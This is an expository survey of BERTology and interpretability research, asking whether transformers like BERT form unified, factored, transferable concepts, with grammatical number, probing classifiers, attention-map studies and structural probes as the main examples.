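# Do standard transformers form well-organised concepts? BERTology and the limits of probing

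## What counts as a well-organised concept in a transformer

A transformer is a kind of neural network, and nearly every modern language model is one. Like other neural networks, it is a mathematical function with millions or billions of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts using examples. Google researchers published the design in 2017. A year later, Google released BERT, a transformer trained to fill in words masked out of ordinary text. So many papers studied what BERT had learned about language that the field became known as BERTology.

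If a transformer has something like the concept of a plural noun, it learned it in training, because nobody programs it in. The concept could be well organised, with one encoding of "plural" used wherever plurals matter, or it could be a collection of special cases that mostly give the right answer. Researchers still disagree about which description fits a standard transformer, and about how much training data a well-organised concept requires. Some of the disagreement arises because they mean different things when they say a model "has" a concept.

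Grammatical number, the difference between *dog* and *dogs*, is a convenient concept for working out what "well-organised" means. In English it has only two values, it appears on both nouns and verbs, and speakers easily extend it to unfamiliar words.

### From text to hidden states

Before a transformer processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It usually splits only the rarer words into pieces. BERT's tokenizer can split off the ending of a plural noun as the token "##s", where the hash marks show that the token continues a word. It can also produce "##s" from the ending of a present-tense verb.

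Each piece enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers that is the same in every sentence. A stack of layers then revises the list based on the surrounding words. The list for a piece after a given layer is its hidden state, or representation, at that layer. The standard small version of BERT has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) shows that after the first few layers, the hidden states of "##s" form two separate clusters, one for the noun ending and one for the verb ending.

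Information moves between words through attention heads, several of which work side by side in every layer. For each position, a head takes a weighted average of material from other positions. *Semantic Representation and Inference for NLP* (2021) gives the standard formula:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ (queries, keys and values) are three different linear transformations of the hidden states, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^\top$ gives a score for how well each position matches every other one. The softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one, which are then used to average the values in $V$. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", a mechanism like this has to carry the information that *boy* is singular to the position of the verb, past the plural *keys*.

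Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict words in a large general collection of text; for BERT this was English Wikipedia and a collection of books. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. A model that skips pre-training is "trained from scratch". This used to be the normal way to build a model for a single task such as translation, as *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) recounts, until pre-training on unlabelled text turned out to work better.

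BERT-like models use the text on both sides of a word, while GPT-like models, the family behind most chatbots, predict the next word from only the text before it. In "the sheep are grazing", BERT's hidden state for *sheep* can therefore carry "plural" because of *are*, but GPT-2's cannot get this information from *are*, which comes later. The difference also changes how researchers score the models. To study agreement, *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (Yu, Sie and colleagues, 2020) compared the probabilities that GPT-2 gave to whole sentences, but for BERT it masked the verb and compared the probabilities of the verb's two forms given the rest of the sentence.

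### A probe for "plural"

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a transformer's hidden states, without changing the transformer itself. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with *dogs* at (0.9, 0.2) and *dog* at (−0.7, 0.3). A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. With weights (2, 0), *dogs* scores 1.8, an 86% probability of "plural", and *dog* scores −1.4, a 20% probability. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction a word's hidden state lies.

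The real thing has the same shape. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, trained probes of the form

$$p(\text{singular}) = \sigma(\theta^\top r + b)$$

where $r$ is one of BERT's 768-number hidden states, $\theta$ holds 768 learned weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the squashing function. For visible nouns and verbs, the probes removed nearly all uncertainty about number at every layer. For a masked verb they could do nothing at the embedding layer, because the mask is the same piece whatever word it hides. Their success then climbed through the first seven layers, as the position filled up with number information from the rest of the sentence.

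### Five things that "has the concept" can mean

Lasri and colleagues' probes establish that number is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can recover it from the hidden state. This is the weakest of the five. The probe may have picked up what they call a spurious encoding, a pattern that correlates with number but plays no part in the model's predictions. Decodability is necessary for use, since a network cannot use information its hidden states lack, but it is not sufficient.

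To show that the model *uses* an encoding, one has to tamper with it and watch the output. Lasri and colleagues erased the directions their probes had found, and BERT got worse at choosing between verb forms such as *go* and *goes*. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, went further and tried to turn singular into plural. They used probes to find a handful of number directions $b_1,\dots,b_k$, measured the hidden state's coordinate $\lambda_j$ along each, and replaced the hidden state $h$ with

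$$\tilde h = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j b_j$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes the number coordinates, and setting it to 2 reverses their signs. With eight directions and a stronger push ($\alpha = 5$) at layer 8, BERT went from 91.7% correct verb forms to 84.6% incorrect ones. This is more informative than a drop to 50% would have been, because crude damage can reduce a model to guessing but seems unlikely to make it reliably wrong in the predicted direction. The test sentences all followed one template, so the effect may be less clear on natural text.

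An encoding is *unified* if the network has one version of it and reuses that version wherever the concept applies. It is *fractured* if the network has several disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts. The terms come from Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, who compare fracture to a program with the same logic pasted into many files with small changes. BERT's handling of number looks at least partly fractured. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT has separate encodings of number for nouns and verbs. Erasing the directions that encode number in nouns from a masked verb had almost no effect, and neither did erasing the verb directions from a noun.

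More recent work on GPT-like models found a simpler structure for subject-verb agreement. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for the part of the hidden state that controls agreement in six models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and found a single axis in the late layers of each. After "The key next to the cabinets", flipping the axis cut the probability of *is* from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of *are* from 0.06 to 0.75. Schiffman located the axis using only *is*, *are*, *was* and *were*, but flipping it also produced errors such as "artificial intelligence have", which suggests that one number variable serves many verbs.

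These findings can be reconciled. Schiffman examined the last position before the verb, where the model is about to predict the verb's form, whereas Lasri and colleagues compared nouns with verbs. A network could easily have one encoding for "this noun is plural" and another for "a plural verb goes here". Whether that counts as fracture depends on whether they are treated as one concept or two, which no measurement can settle.

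*Factored* means that independent concepts stay separate, so that changing one leaves the others alone. The opposite is *entangled*. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an image generator in which the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the foliage behind them. Hao and Linzen tested whether grammatical number is factored in BERT by altering its representations of words other than nouns and verbs along the number directions. This had no effect on how well BERT predicted those words. The same alteration along eight random directions multiplied BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 52.8 on average. This is good evidence that the number directions carry little else, at least for those words, but it doesn't show whether changing *dogs* from plural to singular also disturbs what BERT encodes about dogs.

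Finally, a concept *transfers* if it works on new surface forms. In the psychologist Jean Berko's classic 1958 test, an experimenter shows a child one "wug", then two, and checks whether the child says "wugs". Yu and colleagues adapted this test for BERT and GPT-2. They added two invented nouns to the models' vocabularies, "wug" as a singular and "wuz" as a plural, and fine-tuned on five sentences. After sentences like "The wuz are happy", both models handled the new nouns about as well as familiar ones on a range of agreement tests. They did worse after sentences with an ordinary present-tense verb. Sentences that indicated number only through meaning, such as "The wug worked all alone", helped even less, and no type of singular sentence was enough for both models to reliably learn the grammar of "wug".

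The models also did systematically better on some familiar nouns than on others, and how often a noun occurred in text explained at most 0.1% of the variation. If five sentences can be enough for "wuz", the models should do equally well on all common nouns. Yu and colleagues call this a paradox and leave it unsolved.

Chat models have since done well on the original form of the test. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, asked six models and 160 people to pluralise invented nouns in four languages. The models other than BERT did as well as the people overall, and better in English. BERT scored at floor, but it is built to fill gaps from a fixed vocabulary and is poorly suited to writing out "sottles", so its score may reflect the format more than a failure to learn plurals.

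A correct "-s" is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) concludes that models probably judge the number of a new word by whether an "s" follows it, which is a spelling rule. "Wuz" at least avoids that shortcut. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) describes a stricter test of the choice between *a* and *an*, using invented tokens whose embeddings differ only along the direction that encodes the relevant sound. If the model's choice of article changes along that direction, the model is using the feature on tokens it has never seen.

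Transfer is the property closest to what most people mean by *abstraction*. *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?* (An, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines abstraction as drawing general patterns from concrete instances and applying them flexibly beyond the setting in which they were learned. It tests for this by checking whether training on one task helps with another that has the same rules but different words. Success on such a test does not show that the encoding is unified, because a network with separate encodings of grammatical number for nouns and verbs could still treat "wuz" perfectly. Kumar and colleagues make the general point with two small networks that draw the same image but have radically different internal representations.

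### The two claims in dispute

The claim that probing cannot settle whether transformers abstract seems right for probing alone. A probe score measures how well information can be decoded from the network, whereas abstraction concerns what the network does with new cases. A failed probe settles little either, because the model may use an encoding that the method cannot detect, as Hao and Linzen point out. But the claim does not hold when probing is a step towards an intervention, since probes supplied the directions that Hao and Linzen flipped and that Lasri and colleagues erased. The claim matters for interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, because much of the BERTology literature consists of probe scores.

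The other claim is that vanilla transformers organise their concepts loosely unless they train on very large data. *Abstractors and relational cross-attention* (2023) makes a version of this claim, that standard attention mixes information about relations with information about particular objects and so needs many examples to learn a relation. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, support the exception for large data by proving that, for a large family of tasks, transformers learn abstract relations and extend them to unseen symbols, given enough training data. Kumar and colleagues are more pessimistic, and suspect that performance can keep improving with scale while the representations stay fractured and entangled. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, likewise describes the competence of neural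 networks as spread over many locally reliable fragments, though he says language models need separate treatment.

If a model has a single axis for grammatical number, an interpretability researcher who finds it can read or change number everywhere. Finding the first of six partial axes, however, gives a false sense of understanding the model. Kumar and colleagues add that studying single neurons or small groups of them can hide this kind of disorder, because each piece may look sensible by itself.

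"Vanilla" normally describes a transformer's design, meaning that it has no added parts for grammar, symbols or relations. *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (2026) uses the word this way, for the model that remains when two extra matrices are set to zero. So does *Integral Transformer* (2025), whose "vanilla" model was pre-trained on 128 billion tokens. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) also apply the word to standard models, but they trained theirs from scratch on small datasets, which can give the impression that "vanilla" means "not pre-trained". The distinction matters because a finding about small models trained from scratch may not hold for BERT, which has the same basic design but was pre-trained on a large amount of text.

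"Very large data" can mean more text, and Pantelidou and colleagues' results fit that reading. The models they tested did worst in Catalan, the language with the fewest speakers, and the number of speakers predicted accuracy better than grammatical complexity did. This support is weak because the evidence covers only four languages and uses the number of speakers as a proxy for the amount of training data, which nobody outside the companies can count.

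It can also mean more varied text. *Can a Transformer Pass the Wug Test?* (2021) reports that a transformer trained to inflect words almost completely failed on unseen ones despite abundant training data. Showing it just the uninflected forms of the new words improved its results dramatically, so it probably needed exposure to unfamiliar stems rather than more examples of the endings.

It can also mean training longer on the same examples. Murty and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using 100,000 examples. When earlier researchers would have stopped training, average accuracy on sentences with new structures was below 40%. After many more training steps on the same data, it rose to nearly 90%.

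## How the study of BERT began and grew

Probing is older than the transformer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to two groups that trained classifiers in 2015 to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings. Until then, researchers had mostly judged embeddings by how much they improved a practical system. A good result showed that an embedding contained useful information, but not which information. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), Adi and colleagues made the same criticism of how sentence embeddings were judged, and proposed testing whether a classifier could recover simple properties of a sentence from its embedding.

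In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) introduced ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences. One task was to tell whether the subject was singular or plural, and another was to spot sentences in which a random noun or verb had replaced the original. Most of the networks they tested were LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time and were a standard choice before transformers. After the best type of LSTM was trained on English-French translation, a probe could identify the subject's number 90.3% of the time. With random weights, the same network scored 85.8%. On the replaced-word task it scored 73.3% untrained, and no kind of training raised that above 73.6%.

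Probes did well on the untrained network partly because it received ready-made word embeddings, which already encode grammatical number. In 76% of the test sentences, the subject's number was also the most common number in the sentence, so a probe could often succeed without identifying the subject. A high probe score was therefore weak evidence of learning even before BERT existed.

ELMo, the most influential model of this period, came out in February 2018. It was a two-layer LSTM language model, pre-trained on about 30 million sentences, that gave the same word different representations in different sentences. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) added these representations to existing systems and set records on six tasks. They reported that the lower layer was better for identifying parts of speech and the upper layer for telling apart the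 senses of a word. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) applied linear probes to several kinds of network and found phrase structure at or above the layers that were best for parts of speech.

### BERT and Goldberg's test

Google released BERT in October 2018. It used the text on both sides of a word in every layer, whereas ELMo had combined separate left-to-right and right-to-left models. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported records on eleven tasks, and adapting the model to a new task took only fine-tuning and one extra output layer. The trained model was free to download, so anyone could examine its internals to study why it worked so well.

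In January 2019, *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) tested whether BERT could make verbs agree with their subjects. Goldberg expected it to do badly because a transformer's only built-in information about word order is a position label on each token, and because an earlier comparison had found transformers worse than LSTMs at agreement. He took test sentences from three studies of LSTMs, masked the verb in each, and compared BERT's scores for the verb's singular and plural forms.

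The first set came from Wikipedia and contained "attractors", nouns of the wrong number between the subject and the verb. The smaller version of BERT was right 97% of the time, whether there was one attractor or four. In the second set, random words of the same grammatical type replaced the content words, so that meaning gave no help. BERT scored 83% on this set, and the earlier LSTM scored 74%. The third set consisted of constructed sentences such as "the game that the guard hates is bad". On sentences of this type, BERT scored 89%, people 85% and the LSTM 50%, the same as guessing.

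Goldberg warned that the comparison with LSTMs was not exact. BERT could see the words after the verb, had trained on more text, and was tested only on verbs that were single tokens in its vocabulary. He still concluded that the results suggested real syntactic generalisation. They do show that BERT had learned more than which nouns and verbs usually go together. But a fully abstract rule should work equally well with any words, and BERT scored well below its natural-sentence score on nonsense sentences. The two sets differ in other ways too, and the nonsense set had only 383 pairs, so the gap is weak evidence that BERT's rule was not fully abstract.

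### Reading attention maps

Agreement tests measure only a model's output. To see how BERT produced its output, many researchers studied attention maps. An attention map is the grid of weights that one head assigns between all the tokens in a text. The smaller BERT has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so it produces 144 maps for every input. The maps are tempting to study because they need no trained probe and seem to show directly which words influence which.

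Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each attention head as a ready-made parser. They used *Wall Street Journal* sentences that linguists had annotated with grammatical relations. For each word, they took the other word the head weighted most and checked whether the annotation linked the two. Because related words in English are often next to each other, they compared each head with a baseline that always picks the word a fixed distance away.

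| Relation | Best head | Fixed-distance baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Article and noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

One of BERT's heads finds direct objects quite reliably, although nobody trained BERT to do so. Picking the best of 144 heads for each relation inflates the scores a little, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of 47 points. Another head is fairly good at linking pronouns and other expressions to earlier mentions of the same thing.

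The weak result for subjects is odd given Goldberg's findings. BERT must get the subject's grammatical number to the verb, apparently without relying on one head that always links the two.

No single head came close to parsing a whole sentence, so Clark and colleagues also trained a probe on all 144 attention maps together. It found the correct grammatical parent for 61% of words, and for 77% when it also had word embeddings. A probe that used only word embeddings and the distances between words, without BERT, scored 58%. With maps from a BERT whose layers had random weights, the score fell to 30%, so in this case the syntactic information clearly came from training.

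Much of the attention had nothing to do with grammar. BERT's input includes a separator token that marks the end of each piece of text, and in layers 6 to 10 more than half of all attention went to it, compared with about 1/64 if attention had been spread evenly. Clark and colleagues suspect that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply. In the head that links objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns attend mostly to the separator. They also estimated that, from layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to the separator would hardly affect BERT's output.

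Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, were less impressed by the heads. They fine-tuned BERT on seven language-understanding tasks, sorted about 400 attention maps into five patterns by hand, and trained an image classifier to sort the rest. Four patterns were simple, such as a vertical stripe, where every token attends to a special token, or a diagonal, where each token attends to its neighbour. Only the fifth, irregular pattern seemed likely to reflect anything more interesting about language. It made up 32% to 61% of the maps, depending on the task. The share of maps that do reflect something more interesting could be lower, because an irregular map need not mean anything.

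They then switched heads off by making them spread their attention evenly over the input. Every task had at least one head whose removal improved performance, by between 0.1 and 1.2 percentage points. Switching off the entire first layer improved one task by 3.2 points. The largest gains came on the two smallest datasets, so some of the improvement may be noise, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every head does something important.

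Kovaleva and colleagues also found two heads that seemed to link events to their participants, such as *agitated* to *he* in "He was becoming agitated". Switching off either head did not reduce accuracy on any of the tasks, which suggests that a head can track a meaningful relation without being necessary for the task.

### Why attention weights do not show use

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, had already shown that attention can be only loosely connected to a model's output. In one negative film review, their classifier put much of its attention on the word *waste*, which seems to explain its prediction. But they could move the attention to other words, such as *was*, and get essentially the same prediction. Across a large set of film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and a standard measure of its influence was only about 0.37, where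 1 would mean perfect agreement.

These were mainly LSTM classifiers, not transformers. With a simpler network that processed each word separately before applying attention, the correlation rose to about 0.65. A likely reason is that an LSTM mixes information between words before attention is applied, so a weight on *was* is a weight on a hidden state that already contains information about neighbouring words. The same problem applies to every layer of BERT after the first.

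In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to Jain and Wallace's test. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights by hand, as if the weights were independent of the network that computes them, and a trained network might never produce the alternative weights they found. This is a fair objection to the claim that attention explains nothing, but it does not show that a large weight means a large influence.

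Attention maps can also mislead for a simpler, arithmetical reason. They show only the attention weights, but a head multiplies each weight by a value vector. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a separator whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 to a noun whose value vector has length 2. The separator contributes 0.08 and the noun 0.4, five times as much, despite the noun having a quarter of the weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the whole product. This length still measures only what a head passes on, which later layers may ignore.

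Clark and colleagues replied to Jain and Wallace that they were trying to find out what BERT had learned, not to explain its predictions. For that purpose, a head that reliably finds direct objects is worth knowing about even if some tasks don't use it. Like probes, then, attention maps can show what information is available but not what the model uses.

### What the Primer settled and left open

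*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT, and its title established "BERTology" as the name of the field.

"A Primer in BERTology" reported a wide consensus that syntactic information is most prominent in BERT's middle layers. It also found good evidence that BERT takes subject-verb agreement into account, that probes can recover much of a sentence's parse tree from BERT's hidden states, and that no single attention head contains the whole tree. BERT also seemed larger than necessary, since researchers could remove many heads with little loss in performance.

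There was less evidence about meaning. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, had found that BERT and similar models did much better than non-contextual embeddings on syntactic tasks, but only slightly better on semantic ones. Rogers and colleagues also listed failures that are hard to reconcile with well-organised concepts. In one study, the task was coreference, or identifying which expressions refer to the same thing, and replacing the names changed 85% of BERT's predictions. Rogers and colleagues took this to suggest that BERT had no generic idea of a named entity, even though probes for named entities scored well. In another study, BERT could tell that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but could not infer that houses are bigger than people. Today's language models handle such questions easily, so this failure was not a limit of transformers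 in general.

The main open question was which of the information it encodes BERT uses to make predictions. Rogers and colleagues noted that far fewer papers had studied this than had studied what BERT encodes. Different methods could also give contradictory answers. RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, did worse than the original with one method of extracting parse trees and better with another. Switching off heads was an imperfect test too, because it may change nothing if the same information exists elsewhere in the network. That caveat applies to Kovaleva and colleagues' two heads, and a fractured concept would look like this kind of duplication.

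Belinkov's critique followed in 2021 and appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics* the next year. He questioned the baselines and the choice of probe, and stressed that a model may not use what a probe finds, since researchers train the two separately. He thought researchers should keep probing, but with better controls, and should use interventions to find out what a model uses.

### The shape of the literature

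*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) gives the best overview of research on syntax in transformer language models. This systematic review covers 337 articles and 3,074 results up to July 2025. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. English is the only language studied in 69% of the articles. Much of what researchers know about syntax in transformers is therefore about how BERT and its variants handle English.

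Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered the syntactic information they tested for. Of 140 "mechanistic" studies, which examine internal parts such as heads and neurons, 79% found clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. Many mechanistic studies also use probes, so the two groups overlap and their results are not independent.

Graichen and colleagues caution that publication bias, the tendency for positive findings to be published more often than negative ones, may have inflated the figures. Even allowing for it, they conclude that transformers encode a non-trivial amount of syntax. That seems right, but it doesn't take much for a probe to succeed, as Conneau and colleagues showed with untrained networks.

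The scores the review collected on BLiMP are another reason for caution. BLiMP is an English benchmark of minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability. The average score was 72%, where guessing gives 50%. Median scores were above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for several phenomena that depend more on meaning, such as quantifiers. Probing studies, however, report success about equally often across phenomena. If probe scores measured how well a model had mastered a phenomenon, they should have been lower where the models did worse.

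Interventions could help to explain the mismatch, but only 19% of studies use them.

The number of papers peaked in 2022. Probing studies of BERT-like models then fell from 27 that year to 11 in 2023, after Belinkov's critique appeared in print. Graichen and colleagues suggest growing awareness of the method's limits as a possible cause. Researchers were also moving from BERT to GPT-like models at the time, which would have reduced the number anyway. Mechanistic work has attracted a lot of attention since, but their review found no significant rise in its share of the literature, and probing remains one of the two most common techniques within it.

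## Reading syntax and meaning from hidden states

Most early probes predicted a single property, such as whether a sentence's subject was plural. Grammar as a whole is harder to test this way because it relates all the words of a sentence to each other. Linguists often describe these relations with a dependency parse, a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The dog near the cats barks", the tree links *dog* to *barks* because the dog does the barking, and *cats* to *dog* because "near the cats" describes the dog. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether one simple transformation could recover whole trees from the hidden states of BERT and ELMo.

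### The structural probe

The tree for this sentence has five links: *The–dog*, *dog–barks*, *dog–cats*, *near–cats* and *the–cats*. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them, which can be very different from their distance in the sentence.

| Words | Positions apart in the sentence | Links apart in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| *cats* and *barks* | 1 | 2 |
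| *dog* and *barks* | 4 | 1 |
| *dog* and *cats* | 3 | 1 |
| *near* and *barks* | 3 | 3 |

These links follow Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme. The older scheme that Hewitt and Manning used links *dog* to *cats* through *near*, so *cats* is three links from *barks* instead of two.

A complete list of tree distances determines the tree, as *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves, because two words are neighbours exactly when their distance is one. The list leaves out only which word in each pair depends on the other. If distances between BERT's hidden states matched those in the tree, anyone could read the tree off the hidden states. A direct match is unlikely, since hidden states also encode other things, such as what the words mean. Hewitt and Manning's probe is therefore a matrix $B$ that ideally keeps the syntactic part of a hidden state and discards the rest.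 Its predicted distance between words $i$ and $j$ is

$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the two hidden states and the double bars stand for the length of a vector.

Suppose hidden states had three numbers, with *dog* at (1, 0, 5), *cats* at (1, 1, 4) and *barks* at (0, 0, −3), and the third number had nothing to do with syntax. The squared distance from *barks* is then 65 for *dog* and 51 for *cats*, so the wrong noun is closer. The matrix

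$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

drops the third number. Now *dog* is at squared distance 1 from *barks*, *cats* is at 2, and the two nouns are at 1 from each other, exactly as in the tree.

Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice, and there may be a geometric reason for this. In the example, *dog* has three neighbours (*The*, *cats* and *barks*), each one link from *dog* and two links from the others. Ordinary distances cannot reproduce this, because two points that are each 1 from *dog* and 2 from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, and three points cannot all be opposite one another. With squared distances, the neighbours can each lie 1 unit from *dog* in three perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between any two neighbours is then 1 + 1 = 2.

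To find $B$, Hewitt and Manning used *Wall Street Journal* sentences with known parse trees. Training adjusts $B$ to minimise

$$\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_{T_\ell}(w_i,w_j)-\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2\,\Big|$$

where $d_{T_\ell}(w_i,w_j)$ is the true number of links between two words in sentence $\ell$, and $|s_\ell|$ is the number of words in that sentence. The same matrix has to serve every sentence.

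The predicted distances for a new sentence are only approximate, say 0.9 for *dog* and *cats*, 1.3 for *dog* and *barks*, and 1.8 for *cats* and *barks*. Hewitt and Manning used them to compute a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Here it keeps *dog–cats* and *dog–barks* and leaves out *cats–barks*. The undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true links that the tree contains. If the prediction for *cats* and *barks* had been 1.1, that link would have replaced *dog–barks*, and an otherwise perfect tree would have scored four out of five, or 80%. Linking each word to the next would score two out of five.

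Hewitt and Manning tested both standard sizes of BERT, the 12-layer BERT-base and the 24-layer BERT-large.

| Source of the tree | UUAS |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word embeddings, without context | 26.8% |
| Linking each word to the next, with no model | 48.9% |
| Word embeddings averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7% |
| Word embeddings passed through an untrained LSTM layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
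| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained LSTM is the most informative baseline. It mixes information between words without having learned how, and BERT-base beats it by 20 points, so training must have added much of the syntactic information. The untrained LSTM's trees mostly followed word order, with a few simple deviations.

A second probe used the squared length of $Bh_i$ to predict each word's depth, the number of links between it and the top of the tree. These depths help recover the missing directions of the links, since the deeper of two linked words depends on the other. The probe identified the top word, usually the main verb, in 88.0% of sentences with BERT-base and 64.4% with the untrained LSTM.

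### What a recovered tree shows

The structural probe shows that parse trees can largely be decoded from BERT's hidden states. After a suitable linear transformation, distances between these states approximate distances in the tree, even for sentences that were not used to find the transformation. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, cautions that a probe can show whether a model encodes syntax in a form the probe can extract, but not whether the model learned syntax.

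It is also some evidence for a unified encoding, because one matrix has to handle subjects, objects and every other relation. But accuracy kept improving until $B$ had 64 to 128 rows, each of which picks out one direction in a space of 768 or 1,024 dimensions. That is a small part of the hidden state, but it is enough to hold many separate patterns for different constructions, and an average score does not distinguish these from a single general scheme. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses this method, with 64 rows.

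A probing score depends on the probe and the metric as well as on BERT, so UUAS doesn't measure how much syntax BERT has. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compared the structural probe with a conventional parser that had the same number of adjustable parameters and used the same hidden states. On English, the parser's UUAS was 11.1 points higher. The structural probe scored higher on the correlation between predicted and true distances.

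The blog post also shows how tree distance could explain subject-verb agreement. In four example sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb, the probe kept placing the subject close to the verb, although the trees had mistakes elsewhere, such as linking *the* to a verb. If BERT used closeness in this space to find the subject, it would correctly ignore the nouns in between. But four sentences are only an illustration, and nobody changed the distances to see whether BERT's choice of verb would change too.

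Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, also found evidence of tree structure when they tried to rebuild BERT's representation of a sentence by combining its word embeddings with codes for the words' positions. From layer 5 upwards, codes based on each word's place in a parse tree gave the closest match. At layer 9, the error was 0.0249 with parse trees, 0.0284 with left-to-right order and 0.0338 with random trees. The advantage of parse trees over word order is modest, but it cannot come from branching alone, because random trees did worse than word order.

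### Edge probing: from links to meaning

*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that the structural probe's distances do not capture the type of link between two words. A subject and an object are both one link from their verb, even though the difference between them matters a great deal for meaning. Tenney and colleagues recovered such link types with a method they called edge probing.

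In edge probing, the probe predicts a label for one or two stretches of text. For "Mary pushed John", the stretches might be *pushed* and *Mary*, and the correct label marks Mary as the one who pushed. The probe combines the hidden states inside each stretch into one vector by a weighted average, then passes the vectors to a small two-layer neural network that gives a probability for every possible label. The probe has no access to the other words. In "Mary was pushed by John", the words *pushed* and *Mary* are the same but the correct label is different, so the probe can label both sentences correctly only if the hidden states carry information from the rest of the sentence.

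Tenney and colleagues compared each model with its own word embeddings. The scores below are BERT-large's F1 scores, which penalise both missed and wrong labels, and 100 is perfect. The last column gives the share of the gap between the embeddings' score and 100 that BERT's hidden states closed.

| Task | Word embeddings | BERT-large | Shortfall made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 | 74% |
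| Phrase types | 69.0 | 87.0 | 58% |
| Types of dependency link | 80.2 | 95.4 | 77% |
| Types of named entity | 91.8 | 96.5 | 57% |
| Core semantic roles | 76.3 | 94.6 | 77% |
| Other semantic roles | 76.9 | 86.9 | 43% |
| Relations between entities | 56.2 | 82.4 | 60% |
| Proto-roles, first dataset | 79.6 | 85.8 | 30% |
| Proto-roles, second dataset | 81.6 | 84.1 | 14% |

Core semantic roles record who did what to whom, and other roles cover things like purpose and cause. Proto-roles are finer properties, such as whether Mary was aware of pushing John.

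The results don't fit neatly with Tenney and colleagues' conclusion that context helps mainly with syntax. Core roles did as well as any syntactic task, and relations between entities improved by more points than anything else in the table. But both results are weaker evidence about meaning than they look. Core roles follow syntax closely, since the subject of an active verb is usually the one doing the action. Many relations have giveaway words. In "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", *caused* is enough to suggest cause and effect. When Tenney and colleagues gave a word-embedding probe an unordered list of the sentence's words, it gained more than 70% of ELMo's advantage on the relation task.

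Proto-roles, which depend less on sentence structure, improved least. Some of the shortfall may come from the labels, because people can reasonably disagree about questions such as whether a participant was aware.

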